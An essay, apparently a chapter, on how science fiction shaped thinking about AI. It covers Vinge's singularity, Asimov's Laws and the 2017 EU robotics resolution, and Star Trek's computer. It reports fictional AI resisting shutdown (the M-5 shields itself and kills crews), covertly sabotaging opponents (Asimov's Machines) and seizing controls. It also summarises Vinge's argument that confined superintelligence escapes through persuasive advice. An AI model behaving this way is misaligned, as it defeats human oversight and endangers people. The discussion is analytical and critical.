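SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* places superhuman AI in the Beyond as well, but Vinge's own summary keeps it out.

The limit depends on where a machine is, however well it is designed. A ship's computer becomes less intelligent as the ship flies inwards and more intelligent as it flies outwards. The critic Clute, in his introduction to a 2020 edition, notes that whole civilisations in the upper Beyond tend to move on to the Transcend and vanish from the stories set below it.

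Vinge told Lightspeed that without the Zones he could have covered the same range only as a progression in time, with new things becoming possible as technology improved. The Zones arrange those stages by place instead. Sensible people in the novel can therefore avoid the region where superintelligence exists, whereas in Vinge's forecasts everyone on Earth will live through its arrival together, if it comes at all.

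According to *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction All Over Again* (Brown, 2017), the people of the Straumli Realm, a human civilisation, send an expedition to a long-lost archive at the galaxy's edge, hoping to find information that will make their whole culture wealthy. They wake a hostile superintelligence, called the Blight by other species, that destroyed civilisations in the distant past.

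Vinge opens the prologue of *A Fire Upon the Deep* by admitting how hard a superintelligence is to describe: "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." From then on he shows the Blight, the novel's hostile superintelligence, mostly through its effects, such as populations turned into puppets and frightened messages on a galaxy-wide network. Another superintelligence, a Power called Old One, speaks to the librarian Ravna Bergsndot through Pham Nuwen, a man restored to life after dying on a ship in the Slow Zone. Readers can therefore follow a human character while a far greater mind does the thinking.

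The first chapter of *A Fire Upon the Deep* follows a couple who have fled the laboratory with their own two children and 309 others in frozen sleep. Their daughter has overheard her father say, "We made a monster, and ran". The family escapes towards the Slow Zone, and by the time they reach a planet the automation on their cargo carrier is failing. They abandon the carrier, and the father lands the remaining hull by hand on a single rocket, with "no programs to make things right". The landing is tense because nobody aboard has a good computer. Vinge uses the Zones to explain why, whereas Andy Weir never explains the same lack on the ship in *Project Hail Mary*.

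The heroes cannot outthink the Blight. They win with Countermeasure, a device from the same archive as the Blight that no human designed. It extends the Slow Zone outwards to cover the Blight. According to EBSCO's *A Fire upon the Deep*, the victory also sets back a substantial part of high civilisation. Vinge thus saves the galaxy by moving a boundary he had invented for the plot. He told McCauley (2009), in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview*, that the Zones were "just a fiction to make these stories possible".

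A reader could therefore conclude from the Blight that people who experiment with superintelligence may lose control of it almost immediately, or from the novel's map that the danger is far away and weakens with distance. Vinge believed something close to the first conclusion, but not the second.

### The opaque wall

A year later, Vinge (1993) set out his real forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if they created it before 2005 or after 2030.

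Vinge suggested that science fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the effects, because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do. More and more of them "felt an opaque wall across the future". They could once set unimaginable developments millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable future that would arrive soon.

The plot device and the warning share a premise, which is that a person cannot work out in detail what a much greater mind would do. A novelist who accepts this keeps the mind offstage. An engineer who accepts it has reason to doubt any safety measure that relies on anticipating the machine's next move. Vinge used the premise against two safety proposals:

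- One proposal was to confine the machine and examine its results. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners could surely devise "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free.
- The other was to build rules into the machine, as in Isaac Asimov's robot stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version.

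Vinge expected competition to defeat legal bans too. He quoted the commandment from Herbert's *Dune*, with a slight error, and replied that such laws merely ensure that someone else gets the machines first. He considered human extinction possible but thought it might not be the most frightening outcome, since the new minds might treat people as people treat animals.

The prisoner in the house only thinks faster, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity." In what he called the "strong" kind, the mind is also better. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. A writer can imitate the weak kind with Niven's trick of spending months on a character's few seconds of thought, but Campbell's objection applies fully to the strong kind.

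Vinge based his timetable largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, not on writers' difficulties with their stories, which are no evidence of when anyone will build a superintelligent machine. He also explained how he could be wrong. At a 1992 workshop, a minority of participants suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most researchers assumed. If so, he wrote, the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a human brain, and the singularity might never come. He told McCauley in 2009 that the forecast was still "on track", though he conceded that pure AI had "been in eclipse". He died six years before his forecast window ended.

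The evidence that fiction influenced someone is stronger for Vinge than for *Dune*, because he described the influence himself. When Reason asked about the source of his singularity idea, he named stories by Olaf Stapledon, Poul Anderson and Campbell. He thought he first found the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper, which contains almost the same idea, in the 1990s. He was remembering events from decades earlier, but the Campbell letter fits his account. Fiction led Vinge to the question, but his arguments about confinement and competition don't depend on any story and have to be judged separately.

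### Predicting the win without the moves

The phrase "opaque wall" can mean that a novelist cannot write convincing scenes set beyond the wall, but also that nobody can know anything about what lies there. Vinge's favourite comparison encouraged the second claim. He told Lightspeed that someone could explain the twenty-first century to Mark Twain in a day or two, but never to a goldfish.

Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* uses chess to explore what a person can expect from a better player. Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky cannot predict either man's moves. He can only guess the move that looks best to him, so he would make the same guess for both players. Believing that Kasparov is stronger doesn't help him guess the next move, but it does let him predict who will probably win. If he could predict all of Kasparov's moves, he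 could play as well as Kasparov by making those moves himself.

A novelist who wants to show that match has to supply the moves or cut away to the audience, while a forecaster needs to predict only the result. Campbell's letter was about the moves, so it does not imply that the outcome is unpredictable.

Predicting the result is easier in chess than it would be with a superintelligence. In the comments on *Belief in Intelligence*, a reader pointed out that the prediction also requires knowing that Kasparov is trying to win. The rules of chess define winning, but we have no similar guide to what a superintelligence would want. The comparison supports the prediction that a far more capable mind would probably get its way in a conflict with people, but it can't show whether there would be a conflict or whether people would like the result.

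The economist Robin Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. One of them, Nick Bostrom, called unpredictability a "mental block". He argued that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't expect any action to help. He thought people could predict a good deal from the values the builders gave the machine, unless a serious mistake gave it different ones.

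Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison, arguing that a goldfish fails to understand people because it seems unable to grasp any abstract idea, whereas humans can reason about minds in general, including minds better than their own. In the email discussion that followed, Finney (1998) accepted that people might be like ants compared with such minds, but noted that even ants can predict some of what humans do.

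Vinge (1998) softened his position in *Singularity*, his reply to the discussion, saying only that progress after superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He admitted that he liked to speculate about the post-human world, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so. He even ranked the possibilities, putting a very sudden takeoff, arising from huge numbers of small networked processors, first. He put no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity, second. His 1993 essay had already predicted that superhuman minds would escape from confinement, which he could not have said if he knew nothing about them.

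### The Culture's Minds

Iain M. Banks ignored the advice to keep such minds offstage. In his Culture novels, which he began publishing in 1987, superintelligent machines called Minds run the starships and artificial worlds of a rich and peaceful civilisation. The Minds talk constantly, and long stretches of *Excession* (1996) consist of messages between ships, some of which are conspiring to provoke a war.

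Banks gave human characters something to do by sending them outside the Culture. In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture sends a champion game player named Gurgeh to an empire where a vast, complicated game decides who will rule. He discovers only afterwards that the Culture was using him to bring the empire down. Readers follow a human character through the whole book and see the larger plan through its result, much as Yudkowsky could foresee Kasparov's win. Banks could also make the plan succeed by writing that it did, one of the cheats Yudkowsky lists.

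TechnoLlama's complaint that the Minds talk too much like people is fair. They gossip, sulk and give themselves joke names such as *Of Course I Still Love You*. Banks tells us that Minds explore imaginary universes with different physical laws for pleasure, and how much they enjoy it, but he can't show much of what they find there. Charles Stross ran into the same limit in *Accelerando* (2005), which follows its characters through the singularity. Vinge called it probably the most courageous attempt of its kind, and told Lightspeed that Stross no longer claimed to be realistic by the time the story reached the 2070s.

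Campbell's rule is therefore too broad. Writers can put a superintelligence at the centre of a story, give it a personality and show what it achieves, as long as they don't have to reproduce its best thinking. Banks's Minds also affect what readers expect of AI, but they are mostly kind to humans because Banks made them so, and growing fond of them teaches a reader nothing about what a real superintelligence would want.

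## Asimov's robots and the European Parliament's 2017 resolution

Isaac Asimov (1920–1992), a biochemist who began publishing robot stories in 1940, declared his robots safe, as Banks did with the Minds, but he wrote down the rules that were meant to keep them safe and spent much of his career showing how those rules could go wrong. His Three Laws of Robotics are probably the best-known safety rules in fiction. The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) includes them in a footnote and raises the idea of making some robots "electronic persons". In 2018, more than 150 experts blamed science fiction for that idea.

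### Rules made to go wrong

Asimov grew up on magazine stories in which an inventor builds a robot and the robot destroys him. He found the plot tedious and called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex". Manufacturers put hilts on knives and insulation on electric wires, he argued, so engineers would surely build safeguards into robots. He worked out what those safeguards might be with John W. Campbell, the editor who later told Vinge that nobody could write a superhuman character:

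1. A robot must not injure a human, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

Asimov's robots cannot attack their owners, so he replaced the usual story of revolt with puzzles. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study commissioned by the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, Nevejans (2016) explains that Asimov made the Laws vague on purpose to get more interesting plots. Nevejans also credits him with the first artificial creatures that do not rise up against their creator. This goes too far, because Eando Binder had published "I, Robot", a story about a decent, falsely accused robot, in 1939.

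"Runaround", published in March 1942, was the first story to state all three Laws. Two engineers on Mercury, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the Sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool several miles away. Hours later the engineers find Speedy circling the pool, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan as if drunk.

Powell works out the cause from the Laws. Donovan gave the order casually, so the Second Law pulls Speedy towards the pool only weakly. Speedy was expensive, so the manufacturer gave him an unusually strong Third Law, and gases near the pool could corrode his body. The pull of the order stays the same at every distance, while the danger grows as Speedy gets closer. He therefore advances when he is far from the pool, retreats when he is near it, and circles at the distance where the two effects balance.

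The engineers first try to drive Speedy back by throwing down a chemical that releases more of the harmful gas. This moves the point of balance outwards, and he settles into a wider circle. Powell then walks out into sunlight that will soon kill him. The First Law overrides the other two, so Speedy recovers and carries Powell to safety. Given a firmer order, he then fetches selenium from another pool.

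The solution depends on several conveniences. Speedy is a single machine with a single body, so the fault has a location. Three short rules, which Powell knows by heart, actually govern Speedy's behavior, so Powell can diagnose the fault by watching him and talking to him, without opening him up. Asimov's robopsychologist, Susan Calvin, goes further and interviews robots much as a detective questions suspects. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), she has to find one robot with a weakened First Law among 62 others that look identical.

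Later writers borrowed the pattern, and *Star Trek*'s Data has the "positronic" brain that Asimov invented for his robots. The pattern fits current AI poorly because engineers train a large model instead of writing its rules of behaviour, many copies of the model can run at once, and its explanation of its own conduct may be wrong.

Asimov saw some of these limits. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), vast computers called the Machines manage the world economy. Calvin realises that they have extended the First Law to humanity as a whole and are quietly ruining the careers of people who oppose them. Nobody can check whether the Machines are right or stop them if they are wrong. Asimov later wrote the extension down as a "Zeroth Law", which puts humanity ahead of any individual. This story is closer than "Runaround" to Vinge's warnings, and it leaves the human investigator nothing to fix.

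### Laws for people, then for robots again

Some roboticists found the Laws a nuisance. In September 2010, two British research councils brought about 25 people, including the roboticist Alan Winfield, to the New Forest to discuss the ethics of robotics. Writing from the meeting in *Can robots be Three Laws safe?*, Winfield (2010) said that Asimov's Laws inevitably come up in such discussions, and that he had always insisted they "have no value whatsoever", because they were a device for creating stories. According to Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*, the participants thought fiction and the media had taught people to see robots as an independent species that might help or harm them.

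They answered with five principles, which Winfield, in *The Ethical Roboticist*, sets out:

- Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design them mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
- Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with basic rights.
- Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
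- Robots are manufactured objects. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and it should be clear that a robot is a machine.
- It should be possible to tell who is legally responsible for a robot.

Winfield (2011) described the result as a revised version of Asimov's Laws, "not laws for robots, but guiding principles for roboticists". Robin Murphy and David Woods had already published three laws of "responsible robotics" in 2009, which Robohub reproduces alongside the British ones. Only the first of their laws is a rule for people, covering when they may deploy a robot. The other two are still rules for the robot.

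The British principles are one of the better-documented cases of fiction influencing policy, because the people who wrote them said what they were reacting to. Asimov gave them a familiar format and a mistake to correct, but the content draws more on product safety and ordinary legal responsibility.

More recently, engineers have gone back to writing rules for the robots themselves. In January 2024 Google DeepMind described a system for directing groups of robots under a "Robot Constitution", a list of plain-language rules that begins with a version of Asimov's Laws. In March 2025 a team there released a safety test named ASIMOV with the paper *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). The team built the test questions partly from hospital reports of real injuries. For each question, an AI model uses the constitution to classify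 an action as acceptable or unacceptable.

The team also used software to write the constitutions. The software drafts a rule, looks for situations in which the rule gives a bad answer, and amends it. Asimov used his Laws in a similar way, with each story supplying an awkward case. The best of these constitutions matched human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than rules written by people or no rules, but it still gave the wrong answer to about one question in six. Asimov's robots cannot disobey the Laws, but a language model can misread a written rule, or a user can persuade it to ignore one.

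A companion study from the same group drew its questions from 824 works, mostly science fiction. The choices that AIs and robots made in those works agreed with human judgements 21.2% of the time, whereas a current model with a constitution agreed 95.8% of the time. The gap is weak evidence about how dangerous real machines are. Writers make fictional machines decide badly to serve the plot, so the 21.2% is closer to a measure of Bostrom's good-story bias.

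### What the Parliament adopted

The European Parliament cannot propose EU laws, but it can ask the European Commission to do so. Its Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in January 2015, and Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, wrote the draft report. The full Parliament adopted the resolution on February 16, 2017, by 451 votes to 138 with 20 abstentions, according to its procedure summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*.

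The resolution opens with a recital about fiction, one of the lettered reasons that come before the legal proposals. Members wrote that people "have fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines", usually androids with human features, and cited Frankenstein's monster, the myth of Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Čapek's robot. None of the legal proposals depends on this recital. The recitals that follow concern robot sales, patents, ageing and jobs.

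Members devoted one recital to Asimov, writing that his Laws should be read as addressed to the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert the Laws into machine code. They corrected the title of "Runaround", which the draft gave as "Runabout", but dated the story to 1943 instead of 1942.

Nevejans had told Parliament that the recital was a mistake. Asimov wrote the Laws for robots, as a literary device, and Nevejans thought nobody should treat them as legal principles. The British group had also addressed makers instead of robots, but it rewrote the rules for them. Parliament kept Asimov's wording, so a manufacturer following the Third Law could protect itself only when this did not interfere with obeying orders. Parliament's technical reason for addressing makers is also weaker now, because DeepMind's engineers can give a robot rules in ordinary English, although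 they cannot guarantee that it will follow them.

The differences between the draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), and the final text are more revealing than the literary references.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that surpasses human intellect | Possible within a few decades. If people do not prepare, it could threaten their control over AI and the survival of the species | Possible in the long term, with no consequences given |
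| Asimov's Laws | Addressed to designers until robots become self-aware, if they ever do | Addressed to designers |
| Legal status | Electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations" | Electronic persons "in the long run", responsible for making good any damage they cause |

Members therefore kept the reference to Frankenstein but removed the passage closest to Bostrom's threat model. Elsewhere in the resolution, they did ask that humans keep control of intelligent machines at all times. If they cut the passage because it sounded like science fiction, that would be a disabling effect, but neither text explains why they cut it.

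Most of the resolution is about machines with bodies. Its definition of a smart robot requires "at least a minor physical support", so a program running in a data centre could not qualify, however capable it was. In an interview published by the European Parliament (2017), Delvaux said the report covered self-driving cars, drones, and industrial, care and entertainment robots.

The proposal on legal status came from a problem with compensation. Suppose a delivery robot that learns from experience injures a pedestrian. Under the EU's product liability rules, the pedestrian would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the robot learned the harmful behaviour after leaving the factory, there may be no defect and no particular person whose error explains the accident.

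Parliament asked the Commission to study six ways to deal with this. Five involved insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who paid into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The sixth was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of electronic persons. The pedestrian could then claim against the robot and be paid from money set aside in its name. In the same resolution, members wrote that for the time being "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

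### The open letter and the reply

In April 2018, 156 experts from 14 European countries signed a letter asking the Commission to reject the idea (Delcker, *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, 2018). By June the letter had 257 signatories (RENFORCE Blog, *Legal Status of Robots*, 2018). The main organiser was Nevejans, whose study had failed to persuade the Parliament. The signatories wrote that the proposal overestimated what robots could do, misunderstood self-learning, and relied on a view of robots "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements" (quoted in The Irish Times, *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*).

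Their legal case doesn't depend on fiction. If lawmakers modelled robots' legal personality on that of human beings, robots might acquire rights that conflict with human rights. Cuddy (2018) reported this objection under the headline *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*. If lawmakers modelled it on companies, they would face a problem that Nevejans described in 2016. A company can act in law only because people act for it. If people also act for the robot, electronic personality is a roundabout way of holding them liable, and if nobody does, the law is relying on a machine with no will of its own. Nevejans thought insurance and a compensation fund would serve victims better.

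The signatories also suspected the motives behind the proposal. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, told Delcker it was "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Some manufacturers supported the change, but the industry was divided. At a 2016 trade fair in Munich, a representative of a German manufacturers' association said the plan would be "very bureaucratic" and that electronic persons might be a subject for discussion in 50 years, but not in ten, according to Fortune (2016).

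The evidence for blaming science fiction is thin. Nevejans wrote that advocates of robot personality had a fanciful vision taken from novels and films, but did not name or quote any of them. Sharkey pointed to Sophia, a talking humanoid robot that had received Saudi citizenship and appeared at the United Nations. Both events took place in October 2017, eight months after the vote, so they cannot have influenced it.

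The advocates Delcker interviewed compared robots with companies. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, said electronic personhood "doesn't mean the robot is self-conscious, or can marry another robot". Delcker traces legal personality for organisations back to Pope Innocent IV, who granted it to monasteries in the thirteenth century. Legal scholars had discussed personhood for AI since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum published a long article on it. Lawyers trying to work out who could be sued could therefore have arrived at the idea of electronic persons without drawing on Asimov.

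Critics of the proposal also used fiction. The RENFORCE post, written by a signatory, introduces the question with the films *Bicentennial Man*, about a lovable robot, and *Ex Machina*, about one that deceives a man to escape. Nevejans warned that conscious robots might destroy humanity through natural selection. She also advised the EU to avoid the words "smart robot" because the Golem and later stories had left Europeans afraid of artificial creatures.

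In a 2017 commentary for the University of Oxford, Paula Boddington objected to this treatment of the public. Nevejans first presents fear of robots as a cultural inheritance that might hold back the industry, then accepts it as justified once Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates have expressed it. Boddington thinks the fear was always reasonable, and finds it in Genesis, where creatures able to judge for themselves disobey their maker. The fourth check on claims of influence allows for this, because a belief taken from a story may still be true.

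Delvaux replied on April 13, 2018. Hansens reports in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* that she said the critics had read only part of the report, which asked the Commission to study a legal status but did not call for one. She personally preferred to place responsibility on whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. She had told Delcker that her main aim was to start a public debate.

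The adopted text supports Delvaux, since it lists electronic persons as one of several options to explore. Her draft had gone further, describing the ordinary liability rules as insufficient and calling for new ones on how a machine could be "partly or entirely" responsible for what it does.

### From electronic persons to the AI Act

In 2020, the European Parliament changed its mind about legal personality for AI. Its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* says that harm from AI is nearly always the result of someone "building, deploying or interfering with the systems". It considers legal personality unnecessary because the law can hold the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable, even when nobody can trace a particular decision inside the system. An annex asks legislators to clarify first that AI has "neither legal personality nor human conscience".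 VUB's *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* quotes that line and argues that the Parliament got it wrong, leaving the EU to patch its existing law piece by piece.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU published the final law in July 2024. The Act regulates systems according to the risk they pose. It doesn't mention Asimov or Frankenstein, but it includes several practical ideas from the 2017 resolution.

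| Idea in the 2017 resolution | In the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Electronic persons | Dropped. Duties fall on the companies and people who supply or use AI |
| A smart robot needs a body | Dropped. Software counts as AI |
| Human control | Kept as human oversight of high-risk systems |
| A register of advanced robots | Kept as a database of high-risk systems |
| A "black box" recording what a robot does | Kept as automatic logs for high-risk systems |
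| Robots should be identifiable as robots | Kept and widened. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI |
| A European agency for robotics and AI | Partly kept, as an AI Office inside the Commission |
| Compulsory insurance and compensation funds | Left out |

The Act does not settle who compensates the injured pedestrian. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. However, a revised product liability directive from 2024 treats software as a product.

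During negotiations, the Parliament and the member states added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). A recital about the most capable models mentions problems of control, models that copy themselves, and models that train other models. The concern that members removed from the robotics resolution returned to EU law seven years later, without a reference to Frankenstein.

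Much of the Act is not yet in force. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI took effect on August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendments also simplified obligations for smaller organisations and added restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

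### Misdirection or decoration

The humanlike robot was mostly decorative in the 2017 resolution. The resolution cites the stories, but the gap in liability law and the example of companies better explain its proposal of legal personhood for robots, which is supposed to have come from fiction. That proposal was also only one of six options, and the Parliament abandoned it within four years.

The requirement for a body looks more like misdirection. Like many people who answer surveys about AI, members pictured a robot, and they imagined giving each one its own registration number and fund. That works badly for software that can run as thousands of copies. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026), who helped write the British principles, rejects legal personality for machines. She argues that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, and notes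 how quickly people can copy one. Yet even this requirement may not have come from Asimov, because members compared their scheme with car insurance, and the autonomous machines closest to the market in 2017 were cars and drones.

Fiction did more to distort the coverage. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), Winfield regretted that most reports led with personhood, although the committee had also proposed a code of conduct on responsible innovation for roboticists. IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You’re Sorry* suggests that electronic persons got the attention because it is "much more fun to catastrophize about HAL 9000 and Skynet" than to think about robot insurance. The AI Act left out the insurance scheme, which even Nevejans had supported.

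## Star Trek's computer and the people who build AI

Members of the European Parliament referred to fiction in a few recitals and a footnote. Some executives and engineers at Amazon and Google went further and said they were trying to build a fictional machine, the talking computer in *Star Trek*. *Star Trek* began on American television in 1966 and follows the crews of starships, most famously several named *Enterprise*. Its characters have been talking to computers ever since, so we can compare what the engineers remembered with what the computer does on screen.

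### One machine answers and another advises

*Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994) has two kinds of AI on one ship. The ship's computer responds to anyone who says "Computer". It looks up records, runs the lifts and makes the captain's tea. Data, an android, is an officer with a seat on the bridge. He offers his opinion, as the doctor and the engineer do, and Captain Jean-Luc Picard listens to them before giving the order.

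*Tea, Earl Grey, hot!*, from the University of Toronto, reports that Benett Axtell, a doctoral student there, went through 69,355 lines of dialogue from *The Next Generation* and found 1,372 exchanges with the ship's computers. About 95% were brief and functional. Characters say "Deck Five" in the lift, for example, without adding "please" or "thank you".

Nomura and Dombrowski (2023), in *The Librarian, The Computer, The Android, and Big Data*, searched 774 *Star Trek* novels and compared the words that follow "Computer," with the words that follow "Data,". Characters use the computer as an appliance, telling it to locate people, display images and run or halt programs. They treat Data as a colleague. They put hypothetical cases to him, sometimes begin with "could you", and ask him "who" and "why", which they rarely ask the computer. The comparison is rough, because characters often use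 Data's name in the middle of a sentence, but it agrees with Axtell's count.

The ship's computer is very capable. Nomura and Dombrowski point out that when an officer says "analyze", the computer has to choose the goal, the method and the settings, and the officer is nearly always satisfied with the result. It also builds databases of previously unknown alien languages. In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), the engineer Geordi La Forge asks it for a simulated opponent who could defeat Data. It creates a conscious Professor Moriarty, who starts taking over the ship's controls. The crew seldom asks the computer for help in emergencies, though a computer that can create such a mind from one careless sentence could presumably help with most of them.

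In "Booby Trap" (1989), the *Enterprise* is stuck in an ancient trap, and La Forge looks for a way out with the computer's simulation of one of the ship's designers. They consider giving the computer full control of the ship. La Forge then suggests the opposite, and Picard shuts down almost everything and steers out by hand. The writers kept the captain important by limiting what the computer does more than what it can do.

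### The computer that took command

In "The Ultimate Computer", an episode of the original series first broadcast on March 8, 1968, a machine gets the captain's job. Starfleet installs the M-5, a computer that Richard Daystrom designed to run a whole starship. It does well at first. It picks a landing party and leaves out Captain James Kirk and the ship's doctor as non-essential. After it wins a mock battle against two other ships, Commodore Wesley jokingly calls Kirk "Captain Dunsel", after cadet slang for a part with no useful purpose.

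The M-5 then changes course to destroy an unmanned freighter. When Kirk orders his crew to switch it off, it protects itself with a force field, and a crewman dies trying to disconnect its power. In the next exercise it attacks four friendly ships with full-power weapons, killing 53 people on one and everyone aboard another.

Kirk gets his ship back by arguing with the M-5. Daystrom has copied patterns from his own mind into the computer, so it shares some of his moral beliefs. When Kirk asks what its purpose is, it answers that it exists to protect lives. Kirk points out that it has committed murder, and it accepts the charge, concludes that it must die and shuts itself down. He had already argued two other computers into destroying themselves in 1967 episodes.

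The surviving ships now have permission to destroy the *Enterprise*, and Kirk can't contact them. He leaves his shields down and bets that Wesley will see that the threat has passed. Wesley holds his fire. The script has Kirk save the ship by judging another man correctly, just after a machine's judgement nearly destroyed it. A week later, Kirk is commanding the ship as usual, and the ordinary computer is answering questions.

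A viewer could learn a sensible lesson from the episode: people may find it hard to switch off a machine once they have put it in charge. The remedy is much less useful because it requires a machine with a conscience, which admits guilt when someone explains the charge and then punishes itself. Engineers would need evidence that a real system had such a conscience before relying on it.

### What Amazon and Google wanted to build

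Amazon began developing its voice assistant, Alexa, in 2011, according to WBUR (2021). In a 2016 interview that WBUR replayed, Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, said the company's long-term "vision" was for Alexa to become the computer from *Star Trek*. Bezos sometimes pretended to be that computer as a child, according to Inverse's *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos Says 'Star Trek' Inspired Alexa and Echo*. Rohit Prasad, who spent a decade helping to build Alexa, told Amazon's own website that as a boy in India he would search for a television whenever the series was on, and that the talking computer "made me want to build something just like it". David Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, called the computer Alexa's "north star" at a conference that VentureBeat covered.

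Google staff said much the same. Amit Singhal, who led Google's search rankings team, told Slate (2013) that the *Star Trek* computer was "the ideal that we're aiming to build" and more than a metaphor for explaining the work to outsiders. The Slate journalist had heard Google staff mention the show for years and had assumed it was marketing. Singhal said his team used the computer to settle design questions. Someone might point out that Captain Kirk never pulled out a keyboard, and the team would conclude that it had to improve speech recognition. Fortune (2019) reported that Google's voice project was codenamed Majel, after Majel Barrett, who voiced the computer. Time reported that Singhal also had a prototype made of a wearable device modelled on the crew's communicator.

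Bezos spoke five years after the project started, when Amazon was already selling Alexa and had good reason to associate it with a well-loved series. Singhal's remark about the keyboard is better evidence because it describes how a team made a decision, though he also had a product to promote. The codename is better still, since companies don't usually choose codenames to appeal to customers.

None of this shows that *Star Trek* directly caused voice assistants. Researchers with US military funding were already working on speech understanding in the 1970s, and Apple released Siri on the iPhone in 2011. *Star Trek* more likely helped enable voice assistants, much as fiction can help enable policy, because staff could explain a vague and expensive project by naming a machine that everyone knew.

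They also seem to have remembered the computer as more talkative than it was on screen. Bezos wanted Alexa to be easy to converse with, and Tamar Yehoshua, a director on Google's search team, told Slate that the *Star Trek* computer "can have a conversation with you". Axtell found, by counting, that it seldom does, though it is able to. Stevens writes in *Comparing Voice User Interfaces* that it often carries out a request without any spoken reply. Axtell suggested that companies trying to imitate human conversation might be working towards something people don't want.

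Cosmin Munteanu, Axtell's supervisor, worried in 2021 that the series had led people to overestimate what voice interfaces could do and left them disappointed. Axtell found that people on the *Enterprise* and Alexa owners asked for similar things, such as entertainment or help around the home. The main difference was that the fictional computer could also do heavy analysis, such as scanning an unknown life form.

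### What twenty researchers read

Famous cases like Bezos and Singhal are a poor guide to a whole profession. Dillon (2022) warns in *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* that fiction very rarely influences technology directly, and that many of the stories about such influence are apocryphal. For example, Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a technical magazine, though people often say he invented it in a story.

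Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at Cambridge, and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the UK about what they read for pleasure. *What AI researchers read* combines their answers with evidence others had published and proposes six roles for literature in the field. Dillon's summary gives examples of each.

| Role | Examples |
|---|---|
| Research focus | William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made a network researcher's team think about a cooler interface. Agatha Christie helped a researcher who works on computers and emotion to understand how people behave |
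| Career choice | Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to become an expert in cognitive robotics, a real Susan Calvin |
| Community formation | A major research centre named two shared areas after Asimov and Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a sign that she should read them |
| Science communication | Researchers use *Frankenstein*, *The Terminator* or *Robot and Frank* as examples, or explain why real AI is different |
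| Ethical thinking | One researcher used Andrei Tarkovsky's films to think about minds, and another mentioned *Madame Bovary* |
| Imagining future societies | Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, Banks's Culture novels, and the Bloomsbury group as a model of life after work |

The interviews show that fiction can influence a research career in several ways, most of which don't involve copying a gadget, but they can't establish how common each way is. Even if the twenty researchers had been a random sample and ten had reported some influence, the true share among all UK researchers could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. An influence that none of the twenty mentioned could still affect more than one researcher in ten.

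The researchers were also describing their own motives, often many years later. Someone who says Asimov led them into robotics may have read Asimov because they already liked robots. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard present the work as a pilot, and Dillon says further research needs to test the six categories. There is little else to compare it with. Jordan's 2019 dissertation, *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, describes studies of the subject as scarce and mostly anecdotal.

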